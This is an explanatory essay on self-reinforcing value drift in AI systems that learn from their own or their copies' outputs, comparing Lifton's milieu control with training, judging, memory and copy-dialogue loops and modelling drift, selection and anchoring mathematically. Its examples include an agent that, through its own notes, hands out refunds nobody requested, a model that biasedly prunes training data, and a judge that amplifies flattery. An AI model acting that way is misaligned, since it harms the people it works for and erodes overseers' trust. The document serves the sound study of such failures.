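# Self-reinforcing value drift in AI systems that learn from their own outputs and copies

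## Closed information environments in people and in AI systems

Self-reinforcing value drift is a possible failure of AI systems that learn from material they or their copies produced. Each round of learning moves the system's values a little further from where they began, and each shift contributes to the next. A *value* is an AI system's tendency to favour some outcomes or conduct over others across tasks and wordings. *Value drift* is a lasting, unchosen change in a value. A *loop* is any arrangement in which a system's output feeds into its own or its copies' later learning or behaviour.

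Developers build some of these loops on purpose, for instance by having one model write the exercises for the next. Others form by accident, as when a model's writing ends up on web pages that a later model learns from. Researchers disagree about whether such loops change what a system favours or only make it less able or less coherent, as in *model collapse*, the loss of variety and accuracy that follows when developers repeatedly train models on model-made data. The study of closed human groups offers a precedent for the idea that a closed loop could also shift values.

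### Milieu control

In *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism*, the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton (1961) studied forty Chinese and Western people, whom he interviewed in Hong Kong in 1954 and 1955. They had gone through "thought reform", a programme that the Chinese Communist government ran in prisons, universities and offices. It combined confession of past wrongs with re-education in the official view of the world. Journalists called it brainwashing, but Lifton distrusted the word because it suggested an irresistible method of taking over a mind, which he had not found.

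Lifton sorted what he did find into eight features, and he thought the other seven depended on the one he named *milieu control*, meaning control of human communication within an environment. Its outer side covers everything a person sees, hears, reads, writes and says. Its inner side is what Lifton called the person's "communication with himself". The two are connected because people ordinarily test a belief by comparing outside information with their own private reflections. Without outside information, they can reflect only on approved material, and they gradually lose the means of noticing that anything is wrong. Lifton added that the control never becomes absolute, since some outside information always gets in.

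One of his cases was a Western physician, whom he called Dr. Vincent, who had lived in China for twenty years when the authorities arrested him as a spy. In the first weeks they used plain coercion. Interrogators questioned him through the night, guards kept him in chains, and he went eight days and nights without sleep. He invented a spy ring to make it stop, but the judge rejected the story because its details were inconsistent. Vincent then began to recount real conversations, which the judge relabeled as spying. Vincent had once told an American correspondent that he had seen the Communist army's horse-drawn artillery. The judge called this passing military intelligence, and he called a remark about the price of shoes economic intelligence.

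After about two months the guards took off the chains, and three weeks later Vincent joined his cell's study group, which met for ten to sixteen hours a day. One prisoner read aloud from a Communist newspaper or book, each of the others gave an opinion, and the group criticised it. The group treated silence as resistance, so everyone had to keep voicing "wrong thoughts" for the others to correct. Vincent once wondered aloud why China had not confiscated all capitalist property, as the Soviet Union had. A cellmate explained the official reasons, and Vincent said he agreed because expressing more doubt would have caused him more trouble. At first he only pretended to agree with the group. Over weeks and months he started to apply its judgments to himself, and he told Lifton that the crimes he had invented for his confession came to feel real.

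After three years a judge sentenced Vincent to time already served and expelled him. When Lifton met him, he was torn between the beliefs he had learned in prison and his earlier ones. One evening in Hong Kong he admitted his guilt to a merchant whom he suspected of Communist sympathies, and the next morning he wrote to his wife that he had done nothing. His prison beliefs weakened as he heard about food rationing in north China, saw a new steamer from his own country in the harbour, and read a magazine article on American railway machinery. For a while he missed the study group, where every problem had had a solution, but by his last interviews he condemned his captors outright.

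Vincent's story shows the order of events, but we cannot use it to separate the effect of the closed cell from the effects of chains, lost sleep and fear of execution. He called his belief "a special kind of belief", partly a way to avoid trouble. This raises the question of whether a person who repeats a view also holds it, which is more acute for AI systems.

### Four loops in AI systems

A language model can end up reading mostly its own words in several ways.

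- Training on one's own text: a model writes a few hundred pieces of life advice, and its developer trains the next version on them.
- Grading one's own work: a model gives several answers to a question, a copy of the model ranks them, and training makes the winning answers more likely.
- Keeping notes: a customer-service system records that refunds earned good ratings, rereads the note before the next complaint, and offers a refund that nobody requested.
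- Talking with copies: two running instances of one model hold a long conversation, each continuing from what the other wrote.

An unplanned version of the own-text loop runs through the public web. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026 and corrected for errors in the software that detects AI writing. They estimate that in August 2026 about 24 percent of crawlable pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The figure was 11.6 percent on the best-connected sites and 27.5 percent on the most obscure ones. The share of AI text in any training set may differ, because developers filter what they collect. But the web is a main source of training text, so older models now have some influence on the style and norms of newer ones.

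*Grading one's own work* often comes mixed with an outside check. *AudioRSI* (2026) describes a model that reasons about audio recordings, and the critic in its training is a copy of the model itself. The critic compares each answer with every other answer in a batch, and the average result of those comparisons is the answer's self-critique score. Training then uses the sum

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{outcome}} + \alpha\,R_{\text{self-critique}},$$

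where the first term depends on whether the final answer was correct and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second. The outside term decides between right and wrong answers. Among answers that it scores alike, the model's own taste decides, and that is where a loop has room to work.

Notes can take several forms. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) compares one method that condenses finished tasks into short memory entries and retrieves the most similar entry for a new task with another method that rewrites part of the system's standing instructions. Both belong to a wider class. An *agent* is a model that acts through tools over many steps, and *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) defines a *self-evolving agent* as one that repeatedly modifies its own components in a closed loop. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, from whom the refund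 example comes, write the process as

$$\theta_{i+1} = f(\theta_i, \tau_i, r_i).$$

Here $\theta_i$ stands for the agent's parts before task $i$ (its model, memory, tools and workflow), $\tau_i$ for the record of what it did, and $r_i$ for the feedback it received. The function $f$ turns these into the agent that starts the next task. The feedback may come from the world, such as whether a program runs or crashes, or from the agent's critique of itself. If it comes from the agent, then the agent produced every input to $f$, except for what the task supplied.

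*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) offers one way to measure value drift in conversation. Language models play people with assigned values, and the researchers compare each character's position in its first two conversations with its position over the whole history. This measures how well a model keeps to an assigned role, which is narrower than a change in the model's own tendencies. The two are easy to confuse because both are called value drift.

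### Weights, context and training

How long a change lasts depends on where the system stores it. A model's *weights* are the billions of learned numbers that determine how it responds, and they persist between uses. Its *context* is the text it is currently processing, including instructions, the conversation so far, and any notes the surrounding software has fetched. Training changes the weights, while conversation and note-keeping change only the context unless someone later trains on the result.

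*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) is a convenient example because it describes every stage of training a family of models. The first stage, pretraining, adjusts the weights to make the model better at predicting the next fragment of text, using up to 5.9 trillion fragments for Olmo 3. The pretrained model can continue a document but is a poor assistant. Three more methods shape its behaviour, and each can form part of a loop.

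*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains the model to imitate example responses, including their mannerisms. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes the data as pairs of a prompt and a response, and the training task as still predicting the next fragment of text. If an earlier version of the model wrote the responses, training becomes a closed loop in which the model learns from its own outputs.

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, and shifts the weights to make the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced it as a simpler way to train on human preferences than reinforcement learning. The procedure doesn't require the preferences to be human, so a model can write both answers and choose between them.

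In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model produces answers, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. RL therefore always trains a model on its own outputs, but the scores may come from well outside the model. For mathematics problems, the Olmo team checked answers with fixed rules, so the model's confidence had no effect on the score. They also applied RL to general chat, where no simple rule can determine what a good reply is, so scoring requires judgment. Anyone assessing an RL loop should first look at who or what assigns the score.

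Learning from its own outputs can also limit how much a model changes. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that a model which learns a new task by reinforcement learning (RL) stays closer to its original behaviour than one which learns the task equally well by supervised fine-tuning (SFT). *Retaining by Doing* (2025) attributes the difference mainly to RL's use of the model's own answers. A plausible reason is that RL can only strengthen answers the model already sometimes gives, whereas SFT can pull it towards text it would never have written. Both papers measured how much a model forgets while learning a new task, not how its values change over many rounds. Still, they are evidence against any simple rule that self-generated data is more dangerous than outside data.

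### How far the comparison goes

Vincent's cell and an AI loop have two things in common. The more obvious one is that both lack an *anchor*, which is information from outside the loop that pulls the system back. Vincent could not check a claim about Soviet food supplies until he reached Hong Kong, and the refund system's own notes cannot show that the company is losing money. For an AI system, human text, a fixed judge, or a return to the original model can serve as an anchor.

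The other shared feature is that agreement passes for evidence. Vincent's cellmates all studied the same texts under the same threats, so their unanimity told him very little about whether the texts were true. Copies of a model are in a worse position, since they run on identical weights and differ only in their contexts and in the random choices made while writing. The arithmetic is unforgiving. Suppose ten judges each score an answer with an error of variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two judges have correlation $\rho$. The error of their average then has variance

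$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{10}\right).$$

If the ten judges are independent, $\rho$ is zero and averaging cuts the variance to a tenth. If $\rho$ is 0.8, averaging cuts the variance only to 82 percent of its original value, and the panel is little more reliable than a single judge. Averaging does not reduce an error that all ten judges share.

The comparison fails in several ways, and the first is that nobody directs the drift in the AI system. In the prison, somebody wanted a particular result, and Vincent's cell chief reported on him every day and took instructions from officials. Nobody wants the refund system to give money away, and Shao and colleagues list harm without an outside adversary among the marks of the problem they study. This difference is smaller than it looks, because Lifton observed that thought reform had a momentum of its own, which did not always serve the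 people who ran it. The lack of a controller still affects what outcome to expect, because a prison pushes everyone towards the same doctrine, while an undirected loop could move towards whatever its starting point and scoring favour, or in no consistent direction.

Developers can also keep a copy of a model's original weights and reset the model to it at any time, which nobody could do for Vincent. Some training schemes do this routinely. In several experiments in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026), every round starts from the initial model, and only the newly written text carries over. Resetting the weights does not change that text, so a tendency can still pass from round to round through the data.

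Context is even easier to lose, because when a conversation between two copies ends, its text disappears from both unless the software saves it. A person who leaves a closed group still remembers it, but an AI system carries a conversation forward only if someone has built it a memory. A notes file of a few pages can therefore have more lasting influence than a very long conversation.

Finally, these loops have no equivalent of the chains. Vincent gave way under pain and fear, and some of his apparent conversion was self-protection. His case therefore suggests a mechanism to look for in AI loops, but only experiments on the systems themselves can show how strong the effect is.

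### Five tests for value drift

Quintin Pope gave an early statement of the worry about AI in "Supervising AIs Improving AIs", a research agenda he wrote up from work with Owen Dudney and Roman Engeler when GPT-4 was new. Pope argued that training data that a model makes itself deserves more suspicion than new model designs. A new design may make a model faster or better at using its context, but it seldom makes the model more hostile. Most of a model's behaviour comes from its data.

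In Pope's main example, a model has a slight bias against some group of people. Its developer asks it to clean up the training data by deleting texts that seem factually implausible. The model rates favourable texts about that group as a little less plausible, so it deletes slightly more of them. The next model learns from the remaining texts, becomes more biased, and cleans the data again. The bias grows because of the deletion, which is a form of *selection*, meaning any step that keeps some outputs and discards others before a model learns from them. Pope also distinguished first-order values, which concern whether a model meets people's preferences in a single exchange, from second-order values, which concern whether it keeps doing so over many rounds of learning. He pointed out that ordinary training gives little feedback on second-order values.

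The agenda shows that compounding could happen but does not measure whether it does. Researchers who claim to have found value drift in an experiment have to rule out several more ordinary explanations, and five tests cover most of them.

Take *direction* first. A system whose answers have become erratic will differ from its earlier self on many questions and yet favour nothing new. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two cases with a standard statistical identity,

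$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias is the distance between a system's average answer and the right one, and variance is the scatter of its answers around that average. The researchers asked a model the same question at least thirty times and calculated what fraction of its error came from variance. Questions about values seldom have a right answer, but the system's own starting point can serve as the baseline instead. If an agent gave unrequested refunds in 5 of 100 trials before the loop and in 60 of 100 afterwards, its average has shifted toward giving them. An agent that now refunds too much on one run and too little on the next has become unreliable, which is a different problem from a shift in its average.

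The *conduct* test is whether the change appears in what the system does as well as in what it professes. Vincent professed different things to different people within a day. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave ten language models a standard questionnaire about values and then had them choose between courses of action in 3,000 real dilemmas from Reddit. The models' declared values correlated with the values behind their choices at only about 0.3, compared with about 0.4 among 47 people who took the questionnaire and a sample of the dilemmas. Rewording the prompt also changed the questionnaire scores nearly four times as much as it changed the choices. A shift on a questionnaire is thus weak evidence of drift. Picking one of four listed options is still not the same as acting, so the best evidence comes from agents working on actual tasks.

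A third test holds competence constant. Safety researchers often report a *refusal rate*, the share of harmful requests that a system declines. This rate can fall because the system has come to care less about harm or because it has become worse at recognising harmful requests, and researchers can't tell which from the rate alone. Roe and colleagues partly address this by having a separate model give each response separate scores for the trait under study and for coherence. Huang and colleagues used a stricter method in a side experiment on how well models act the part of someone who holds a given value. They included an analysis limited to questions on which the model had already shown that it could recognise the option matching that value. The same filter would suit a drift experiment, which would count only the harmful requests that the later version can still identify as harmful.

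Comparison with a matched system outside the loop matters because behaviour can shift for reasons unrelated to self-made material. The tasks may have become harder, or further training of any kind may have weakened the model's existing habits. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) runs each self-evolving agent beside a baseline that gets the same stream of tasks but never updates itself, and subtracts the baseline's change from the agent's. This isolates the effect of updating. Isolating the effect of the loop also requires a control that updates just as often on material from elsewhere, such as human text or another model's notes, because ordinary fine-tuning might have caused the same change.

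The last test is *growth*, and it separates self-reinforcing drift from every other kind. A trait can grow from round to round (*amplification*), stay level (*persistence*) or fade (*decay*), and only amplification is self-reinforcing. Roe and colleagues give it a numerical definition. They score a trait from 1 to 100 in each generation and subtract the score of the seed model, the one into which they first trained the trait:

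$$\Delta_j = s(M_j) - s(M_{\text{seed}}).$$

A run counts as amplification if this difference reaches 15 points in the fourth round or later, a threshold they set above the noise in their scoring. The rule is workable but slightly generous, since one high score in a late round would satisfy it even if the trait fell back afterwards. A steady climb over successive rounds is better evidence of amplification. A single jump that then stays level can still be harmful value drift, but the loop is preserving the change rather than adding to it.

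## The mathematics of learning from one's own output

When a model learns from its own output, a trait can become more common from one round to the next because of chance, the model's existing leaning towards it, or selection. Simple mathematical models of these forces can be worked by hand, and they predict different curves for how common the trait is over successive rounds. Suppose that 10 percent of the life advice an AI model writes flatters the reader, and that each new version learns from advice the previous version wrote.

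### Chance and model collapse

Say the model writes 300 pieces of advice, and its developer trains the next version on all of them. Nothing in this process favours flattery. But a batch of 300 will rarely contain exactly 30 flattering pieces, and if it happens to contain 26 or 35, the next version learns that share instead. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, analysed the same situation for words in a very simple text model. He found that it is Wright–Fisher drift, the process that population geneticists use to explain how a gene's frequency wanders in a small population. If $p_t$ is the trait's share in round $t$, and each new batch of $M$ outputs replaces the last, then

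$$\mathbb{E}[p_{t+1}] = p_t, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(p_{t+1}) = \frac{p_t(1-p_t)}{M}.$$

The expected share of flattery stays constant, and the damage comes from random variation around it. Chance typically moves the share by 1.7 percentage points in the first round. Nothing pulls it back, so these errors accumulate, and after twelve rounds a typical run is about 6 points from where it began.

Rare traits are the most likely to be lost. If a trait appears in a share $p$ of outputs, the probability that a batch of $M$ outputs contains no example of it is $(1-p)^M$. With 300 outputs, this probability is practically zero for a trait with a 10 percent share, about 5 percent for a 1 percent share, and 74 percent for a 0.1 percent share. A learner that reproduces only what was in its last batch can't recover a trait that was missing from even one batch.

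This loss of rare forms is the core of model collapse. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) summarizes the work of Shumailov and colleagues, who began the systematic study of model collapse in 2024 and divided it into two stages. In the early stage, errors accumulate and the model moves away from the original data, and in the late stage, infrequent events disappear permanently. Riis fitted a model that predicts each word from the two before it to Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction, then repeatedly retrained it on its own output. Over ten rounds, the rarer word sequences vanished, the model had to rely on shorter stretches of context, and its prose became more generic.

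Common words last much longer than rare ones. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) proves that a word that occurs $c$ times in the original data survives $k$ rounds with probability at least $1 - e^{-c/k}$. A word that occurs 1,000 times is almost certain to survive 100 rounds, while the guaranteed minimum probability for a word that occurs ten times is only about 10 percent.

All of this assumes that each batch replaces the one before. If the developer keeps the old data and adds each new batch to it, the batch from round $t$ makes up only about $1/t$ of the total, so its random error adds only $1/t^2$ as much variance as the first round's. The total variance then stays below 1.65 times the first round's, because the sum $1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac19 + \dots$ never exceeds 1.65, whereas under replacement every round adds nearly as much variance as the first.

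Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, proved a far more general version for models fitted by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the data most probable. Given smoothness conditions and large enough batches, their bound on the final model's error doesn't depend on the number of rounds, even though the share of real data shrinks towards zero. They also constructed cases that violate the conditions, in which the second model can already be badly wrong even with all the original data still in the training set.

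Much of the disagreement about how serious collapse is comes from people studying different loops. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) lists what earlier work found to matter: how good the first model is, how much real data remains, and how the amount of training data changes over time. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that small fixed proportions of human data are insufficient and that more is needed than earlier analyses implied. A loop that involves no training may not lose variety. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) studies a fixed model that repeatedly processes its own output, and finds that the mathematics allows the variety of sentences to increase.

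Resampling does not favour any trait, so it is a poor explanation for self-reinforcing value drift, but a single run can still look like drift. Under full replacement, every trait eventually either disappears or takes over, and its chance of taking over equals its starting share. If one answer in ten contains flattery at the start, one loop in ten would end with flattery in every answer by chance alone. With 300 outputs a round, this takes roughly 200 rounds on average for the trait to either disappear or take over. With 50,000 outputs a round, chance moves the share by less than half a percentage point over twelve rounds. Researchers who see a trait climb in one small run should therefore repeat the run before they look for a cause.

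### Convergence to the prior

Real learners do more than copy a batch, because they find some patterns easier to learn than others. In the psychologist Frederic Bartlett's experiments, each person reproduced a story or picture from the previous person's version, and the content moved towards what the participants found natural. *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* compares these experiments with loops between AI models.

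Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where such chains end up. A Bayesian learner starts with a *prior*, a probability $P(h)$ for each hypothesis $h$ before it sees any data. After seeing data $d$ it has a *posterior*,

$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(d)}.$$

The learner picks one hypothesis at random according to these posterior probabilities and uses it to produce new data. The next learner has the same prior and sees only the new data. Griffiths and Kalish proved that the probability of finding hypothesis $h$ far along the chain converges to $P(h)$, whatever the first learner saw. The proof rests on one identity:

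$$\sum_d P(h \mid d)\,P(d) = P(h).$$

If one generation's hypotheses already follow the prior, its data follow $P(d)$, and the next generation's hypotheses follow the prior again. The chain also converges to the prior from other starting points, because the prior influences every learner but only the first learner sees the original data. Convergence only requires that learners can get from any hypothesis to any other, which takes some noise or some overlap between the hypotheses.

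In their simplest example, two languages agree about half of all objects. Speakers make a mistake 5 percent of the time, each learner hears one utterance, and each learner's prior probability for the first language is 60 percent. If the first learner speaks the second language, the next three learners have a 36, 50 and 56 percent chance, respectively, of speaking the first. For later learners, the chance levels off at 60 percent.

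The result changes if learners choose the most likely hypothesis instead of sampling. In the same example, the first language ends up with 95 percent of learners. That share would be the same with a prior of 51 percent or 90 percent, because half of the utterances carry no information about which language the speaker used, and on those the learner always picks the favourite, however slight its lead. Noise and overlap between the languages determine the final share, and the strength of the prior matters only if it is so strong that a single contrary utterance can't outweigh it. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* concludes that a weak bias in learners can be enough to produce a nearly universal feature of human languages.

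It isn't settled which case is closer to AI training. Griffiths and Kalish mention that one can read gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, as a search for the most likely hypothesis. If that reading holds for language models, repeatedly training a model on its own output could turn a slight leaning into a dominant one, even with no judge involved.

Some evidence suggests that language models behave like the learners in the theorem. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) gave GPT-4 the results of ten coin flips and asked it to estimate the coin's bias. A program then simulated ten flips with that bias, and the results went into the next prompt. They ran 100 such chains for twelve rounds each, starting from coins that came up heads 30, 50 or 70 percent of the time. Most of the estimates gradually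 moved close to 0 or 100 percent. Chains of people show a similar pattern, though Zhu and Griffiths could compare the human and machine results only by eye. GPT-4's weights never changed, so the experiment covers only learning from context.

In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) ran ten generations of training with two models of about seven billion weights each. In every generation they trained the same base model on 50,000 passages written by the previous generation. They used a correlation to measure how consistently similar meanings received similar sentence structures. It rose to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. When they started from artificially regular text, it rose from 0.52 to 0.54, then fell to 0.33. Ordinary accounts of collapse predict only decline, so the early rise is evidence that the learner's leanings influenced the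 results. Short experiments can mislead here, since anyone who stopped after three generations would have reported growth. Guo and colleagues call the link to Bayesian learners a structural correspondence, which is weaker than a mathematical equivalence.

The 2007 theorem also requires every learner to have the same prior. That fits loops that restart from the same initial model each round, as in Guo and colleagues' work and several of Roe and colleagues' experiments. The theorem doesn't cover loops that keep training the same weights, because each round changes the prior for the next. I expect such loops to be harder to predict.

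Chance and the prior can operate together. *Neutral evolution* (2011) discusses work by Reali and Griffiths showing that a chain of Bayesian learners can follow the same kind of random process that geneticists use, with the prior as an added pull. If the advice model's prior is worth ten extra pieces of advice, five of them flattering, then after a batch with 30 flattering pieces in 300, the next version's expected share of flattering advice is $35/310$, or 11.3 percent. The expected share keeps rising towards 50 percent, but each step is smaller than the one before, so the growth isn't self-reinforcing.

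### Selection by a fixed judge

The effects of selection compound when a model is repeatedly retrained on its own selected outputs. Users of the image generator Midjourney get four pictures for each prompt and enlarge the one they like. A dataset called JourneyDB collects only the enlarged pictures. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) asked what happens if developers keep retraining a model on pictures that users have chosen this way.

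In their model, the judge sees $K$ outputs and picks each with a probability proportional to $e^{r(x)}$, where $r(x)$ is the output's score. The next model learns exactly the distribution of the winners:

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,G_t(x), \qquad G_t(x) = K\cdot\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{v(x)}{v(x)+v(y_1)+\dots+v(y_{K-1})}\right],$$

where $v(x)$ is short for $e^{r(x)}$ and $y_1, \dots, y_{K-1}$ are the other candidates, which come from the same model. The factor $G_t(x)$ is above 1 for outputs that tend to win and below 1 for outputs that tend to lose.

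Take $K = 2$ and go back to the advice model. A judge compares two pieces of advice and keeps one. If one flatters and the other doesn't, the judge picks the flattering piece 60 percent of the time, and otherwise the judge has no preference. Both pieces flatter with probability $p^2$, and exactly one does with probability $2p(1-p)$, so the flattering share of the winners is

$$p' = p^2 + 0.6 \cdot 2p(1-p) = p + 0.2\,p(1-p).$$

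The share of flattering advice rises from 10 percent to 11.8, 13.9 and 16.3 percent in the first three rounds. The steps grow because mixed pairs, the only ones where the judge's preference matters, become more common. The share passes 50 percent in round 12 and 90 percent in round 22. The steps shrink after the halfway mark because there is less unflattering advice left to remove.

Ferbach and colleagues proved the same pattern for any fixed score $r(x)$ with an upper limit. The average of $e^{r(x)}$ rises each round by at least an amount proportional to its variance. The loop therefore moves fastest when outputs differ most in score, and it stops when they all score alike. In the limit, the model produces only the highest-scoring outputs that the original model could produce, in the same relative proportions as at the start.

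Selection can't introduce a trait that the first model never showed, because multiplying a probability of zero by anything gives zero. If the judge gives two styles the same top score, selection doesn't change their ratio. In the idealised case, a developer can therefore work out where a curated loop could end by finding what the judge scores highest among the first model's behaviours, including very rare ones.

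The same preference changes the model faster when the judge has more candidates to choose from. With a very large number of outputs, each round multiplies the odds of flattery by 1.5, and its share passes half in round 6. In this limit, Ferbach and colleagues also found an exact link with reinforcement learning from human feedback. That method maximises a score minus $\beta$ times the model's *KL divergence* from its starting point, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Running the loop for $t$ rounds gives the same model as this method with $\beta = 1/t$. Each further round is therefore equivalent to reducing the penalty for moving away from the original model, although nobody has changed a setting.

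A weaker preference takes longer but can still decide the outcome. If the judge picks flattery in only 51 percent of mixed pairs, the expected share needs about 110 rounds to reach half. Over that many rounds, chance can also affect the result. With 300 winners a round, a standard formula from population genetics gives flattery about a 70 percent probability of eventually taking over, compared with 10 percent when the judge has no preference. A bias that researchers would struggle to detect in a single round can therefore decide most runs, if the loop continues long enough and nothing counteracts the bias.

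What could hold it back is an anchor. Suppose that 20 percent of each round's training data comes from a fixed source in which 10 percent of the advice flatters. Then

$$p' = 0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.8\,\bigl[p + 0.2\,p(1-p)\bigr],$$

and the share settles at 25 percent. The anchor stops the runaway growth but doesn't restore the original 10 percent. The amount of fixed data matters a great deal in this range. With half the data from the fixed source the share settles at 12 percent, with a tenth at 55 percent, and with a twentieth at 77 percent. The change is steep because the judge multiplies a rare trait by nearly 1.2 each round, so fixed data has to make up more than a sixth of the mix before it outweighs that factor. Below a sixth, flattery would persist even if the fixed source contained none.

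Ferbach and colleagues also show in general that when every round includes real data, the model stays within a bounded distance of the real distribution, but its average score remains above the starting level. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) adds that if some of the people selecting outputs choose against the main preference, convergence is no longer guaranteed, and real data alone doesn't restore that guarantee.

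The table puts the forces side by side, using the numbers from the examples above. The first row gives the average over many runs.

| What acts on the trait | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 12 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance alone | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| A prior worth ten examples, half flattering | 10% | 11.3% | 12.5% | 13.7% | 23% | 50% |
| A judge that picks flattery in 60% of mixed pairs | 10% | 11.8% | 13.9% | 16.3% | 53% | 100% |
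| The same judge, with 20% fixed data | 10% | 11.4% | 12.8% | 14.0% | 21% | 25% |

In the first three rounds the bottom three rows differ by less than three points, which is about what chance alone produces in a batch of 300. A three-round experiment could show that something pushes the trait upwards, but probably not whether the push was getting stronger.

Selection can also preserve what a loop would otherwise lose. Guo and colleagues repeated their experiment with two filters. Keeping the best 70 percent of the passages sustained the sentence structure they were tracking, but keeping a random 70 percent did not. A larger, separate model scored each passage on whether its content was consistent and whether a reader could recover it. Riis similarly concluded from theory that text becomes shallower if publication simply reflects what is already common, but that rules rewarding quality or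 correctness can sustain deeper structure indefinitely.

### Preferences that change with the model

A fixed judge is a strong assumption. People's tastes shift with what they read and see, and where the judge is a copy of the model, training may change the judge as well. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, added the first of these effects to the equations. Their users prefer certain features, which a list of numbers $w_t$ describes, and after each round this preference moves a little towards the average features of what the model now produces:

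$$w_{t+1} = (1-\beta)\,w_t + \beta\,\bar\varphi(p_{t+1}).$$

Here $\bar\varphi(p_{t+1})$ is that average, and $\beta$ is now the speed at which users adapt. The full version adds a step that keeps the preference within a fixed range.

Without outside data, this system has one possible end state for each kind of output. In that state, the model produces only that kind, and users have come to prefer it. When the kinds have distinct features, every end state is an *attractor*, a state that a repeated process tends towards from many starting points, and the system's starting point determines which one it reaches. However, the proof guarantees lock-in only when one kind of output already makes up more than three quarters of what the model produces.

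If the developer mixes enough reference data (fixed real data) into each round, the system reaches the same end state from any starting point. For users of moderate decisiveness ($\tau = 1$ in the paper's notation), the proof requires synthetic data to make up less than 0.3 percent of the mix. That limit comes from worst-case constants, and the experiments needed much less reference data.

In the main experiment, an image model trained on ten classes, such as aeroplanes and cats, went through 20 rounds of selection and retraining. When the data was purely synthetic and users initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10 percent to over 95 percent. When users initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate. When 90 percent of each round's data was real, all ten classes kept close to equal shares, whichever class users initially preferred.

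I think this experiment supports the claim about reference data better than the claim about changing tastes. The users began with a complete preference for one class and adapted by only 1 percent per round, so a fixed preference would have picked the same winner. The experiment shows that different judges lead to different outcomes, as Ferbach and colleagues had already predicted, but not that the model's output created a preference users did not have.

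The content of the anchor data matters as well as the amount. Wei and colleagues wanted each of four classes that users did not favour to keep at least 8 percent of the output. When an even mix of real images made up half of the data, all four classes fell below the target. When real images made up only a third of the data but the mix was designed to favour the threatened classes, all four stayed above it. By their cost figures, the designed mix was slightly more expensive to collect, because images of the threatened classes cost more. For values, this suggests choosing anchor data that contains plenty of the conduct a loop is likely to erode. Ordinary human text may not contain enough of it.

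### Whether isolated systems must lose their safety

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Devil Behind Moltbook* that no society of AI agents can keep evolving, stay completely isolated from human input, and remain safe all at once. This is a much stronger claim than any of the results so far. They support it with small experiments and examples from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but because the claim covers all such systems, it depends on the mathematics.

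They write $\pi^*$ for the ideal distribution of outputs by human standards of safety and $\Theta_t$ for the state of all the agents in round $t$. Isolation means that the next state depends on human standards only through the current state. A theorem called the data processing inequality then gives

$$I(\pi^*;\Theta_{t+1}) \le I(\pi^*;\Theta_t),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In plain terms, agents that never hear from humans again can't learn anything new about what humans want.

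The inequality rules out gains in information about human values, but it leaves open whether that information falls, because the sign is "less than or equal to". Agents that improve at chess while keeping everything they know about human values satisfy it with no loss. It also leaves open whether conduct gets worse, since a system could keep all its information about human standards and still violate every one of them.

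The paper also appeals to the second law of thermodynamics, comparing safety to an ordered state that decays unless someone supplies energy. The proof doesn't use this analogy. The analogy also fits model collapse badly, because a collapsing model's outputs become more uniform, so their entropy falls.

Wang and colleagues need a further step to get from "cannot rise" to "must fall". Suppose a safe behaviour ought to be fairly common, but the agents now show it so rarely that a batch of $N$ outputs contains about one example or none. Many batches will then contain no examples. They assume that whenever a batch contains neither the behaviour nor anything close to it, training reduces the behaviour's probability by some fraction, apart from a small error term. They conclude that the behaviour decays systematically.

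This step starts from agents that have already lost most of the behaviour, so it can't show that safe agents will get into that condition. The assumption also covers only the rounds in which the behaviour is missing. With one expected example per batch, about 37 percent of batches contain none, but others contain two or three, and those push the share up. In Riis's model the two effects cancel exactly, so the expected share stays level. Any one rare behaviour could still be lost permanently, but that risk applies equally to rare harmful behaviour. Harmful outputs are usually the rare ones in a well-trained model, so by the same argument, isolation would make some systems safer.

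The paper's measure of safety also combines harmful behavior with a loss of variety. The measure is the KL divergence between the ideal distribution and the agents' actual one, and the paper's own decomposition shows that it grows when agents produce more unsafe outputs and also when they produce a narrower range of safe ones. Suppose the ideal is to decline harmful requests, half the time with an explanation and half the time without. A system that always declines, but explains itself only 10 percent of the time, has a divergence of 0.51. A system that keeps the even balance but complies with 10 percent of the requests has a divergence of 0.11. By this measure, the system that never does anything harmful is almost five times further from safety. A proof that the divergence grows therefore does not distinguish value drift from collapse, because the agents' outputs could become less varied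 without becoming more harmful.

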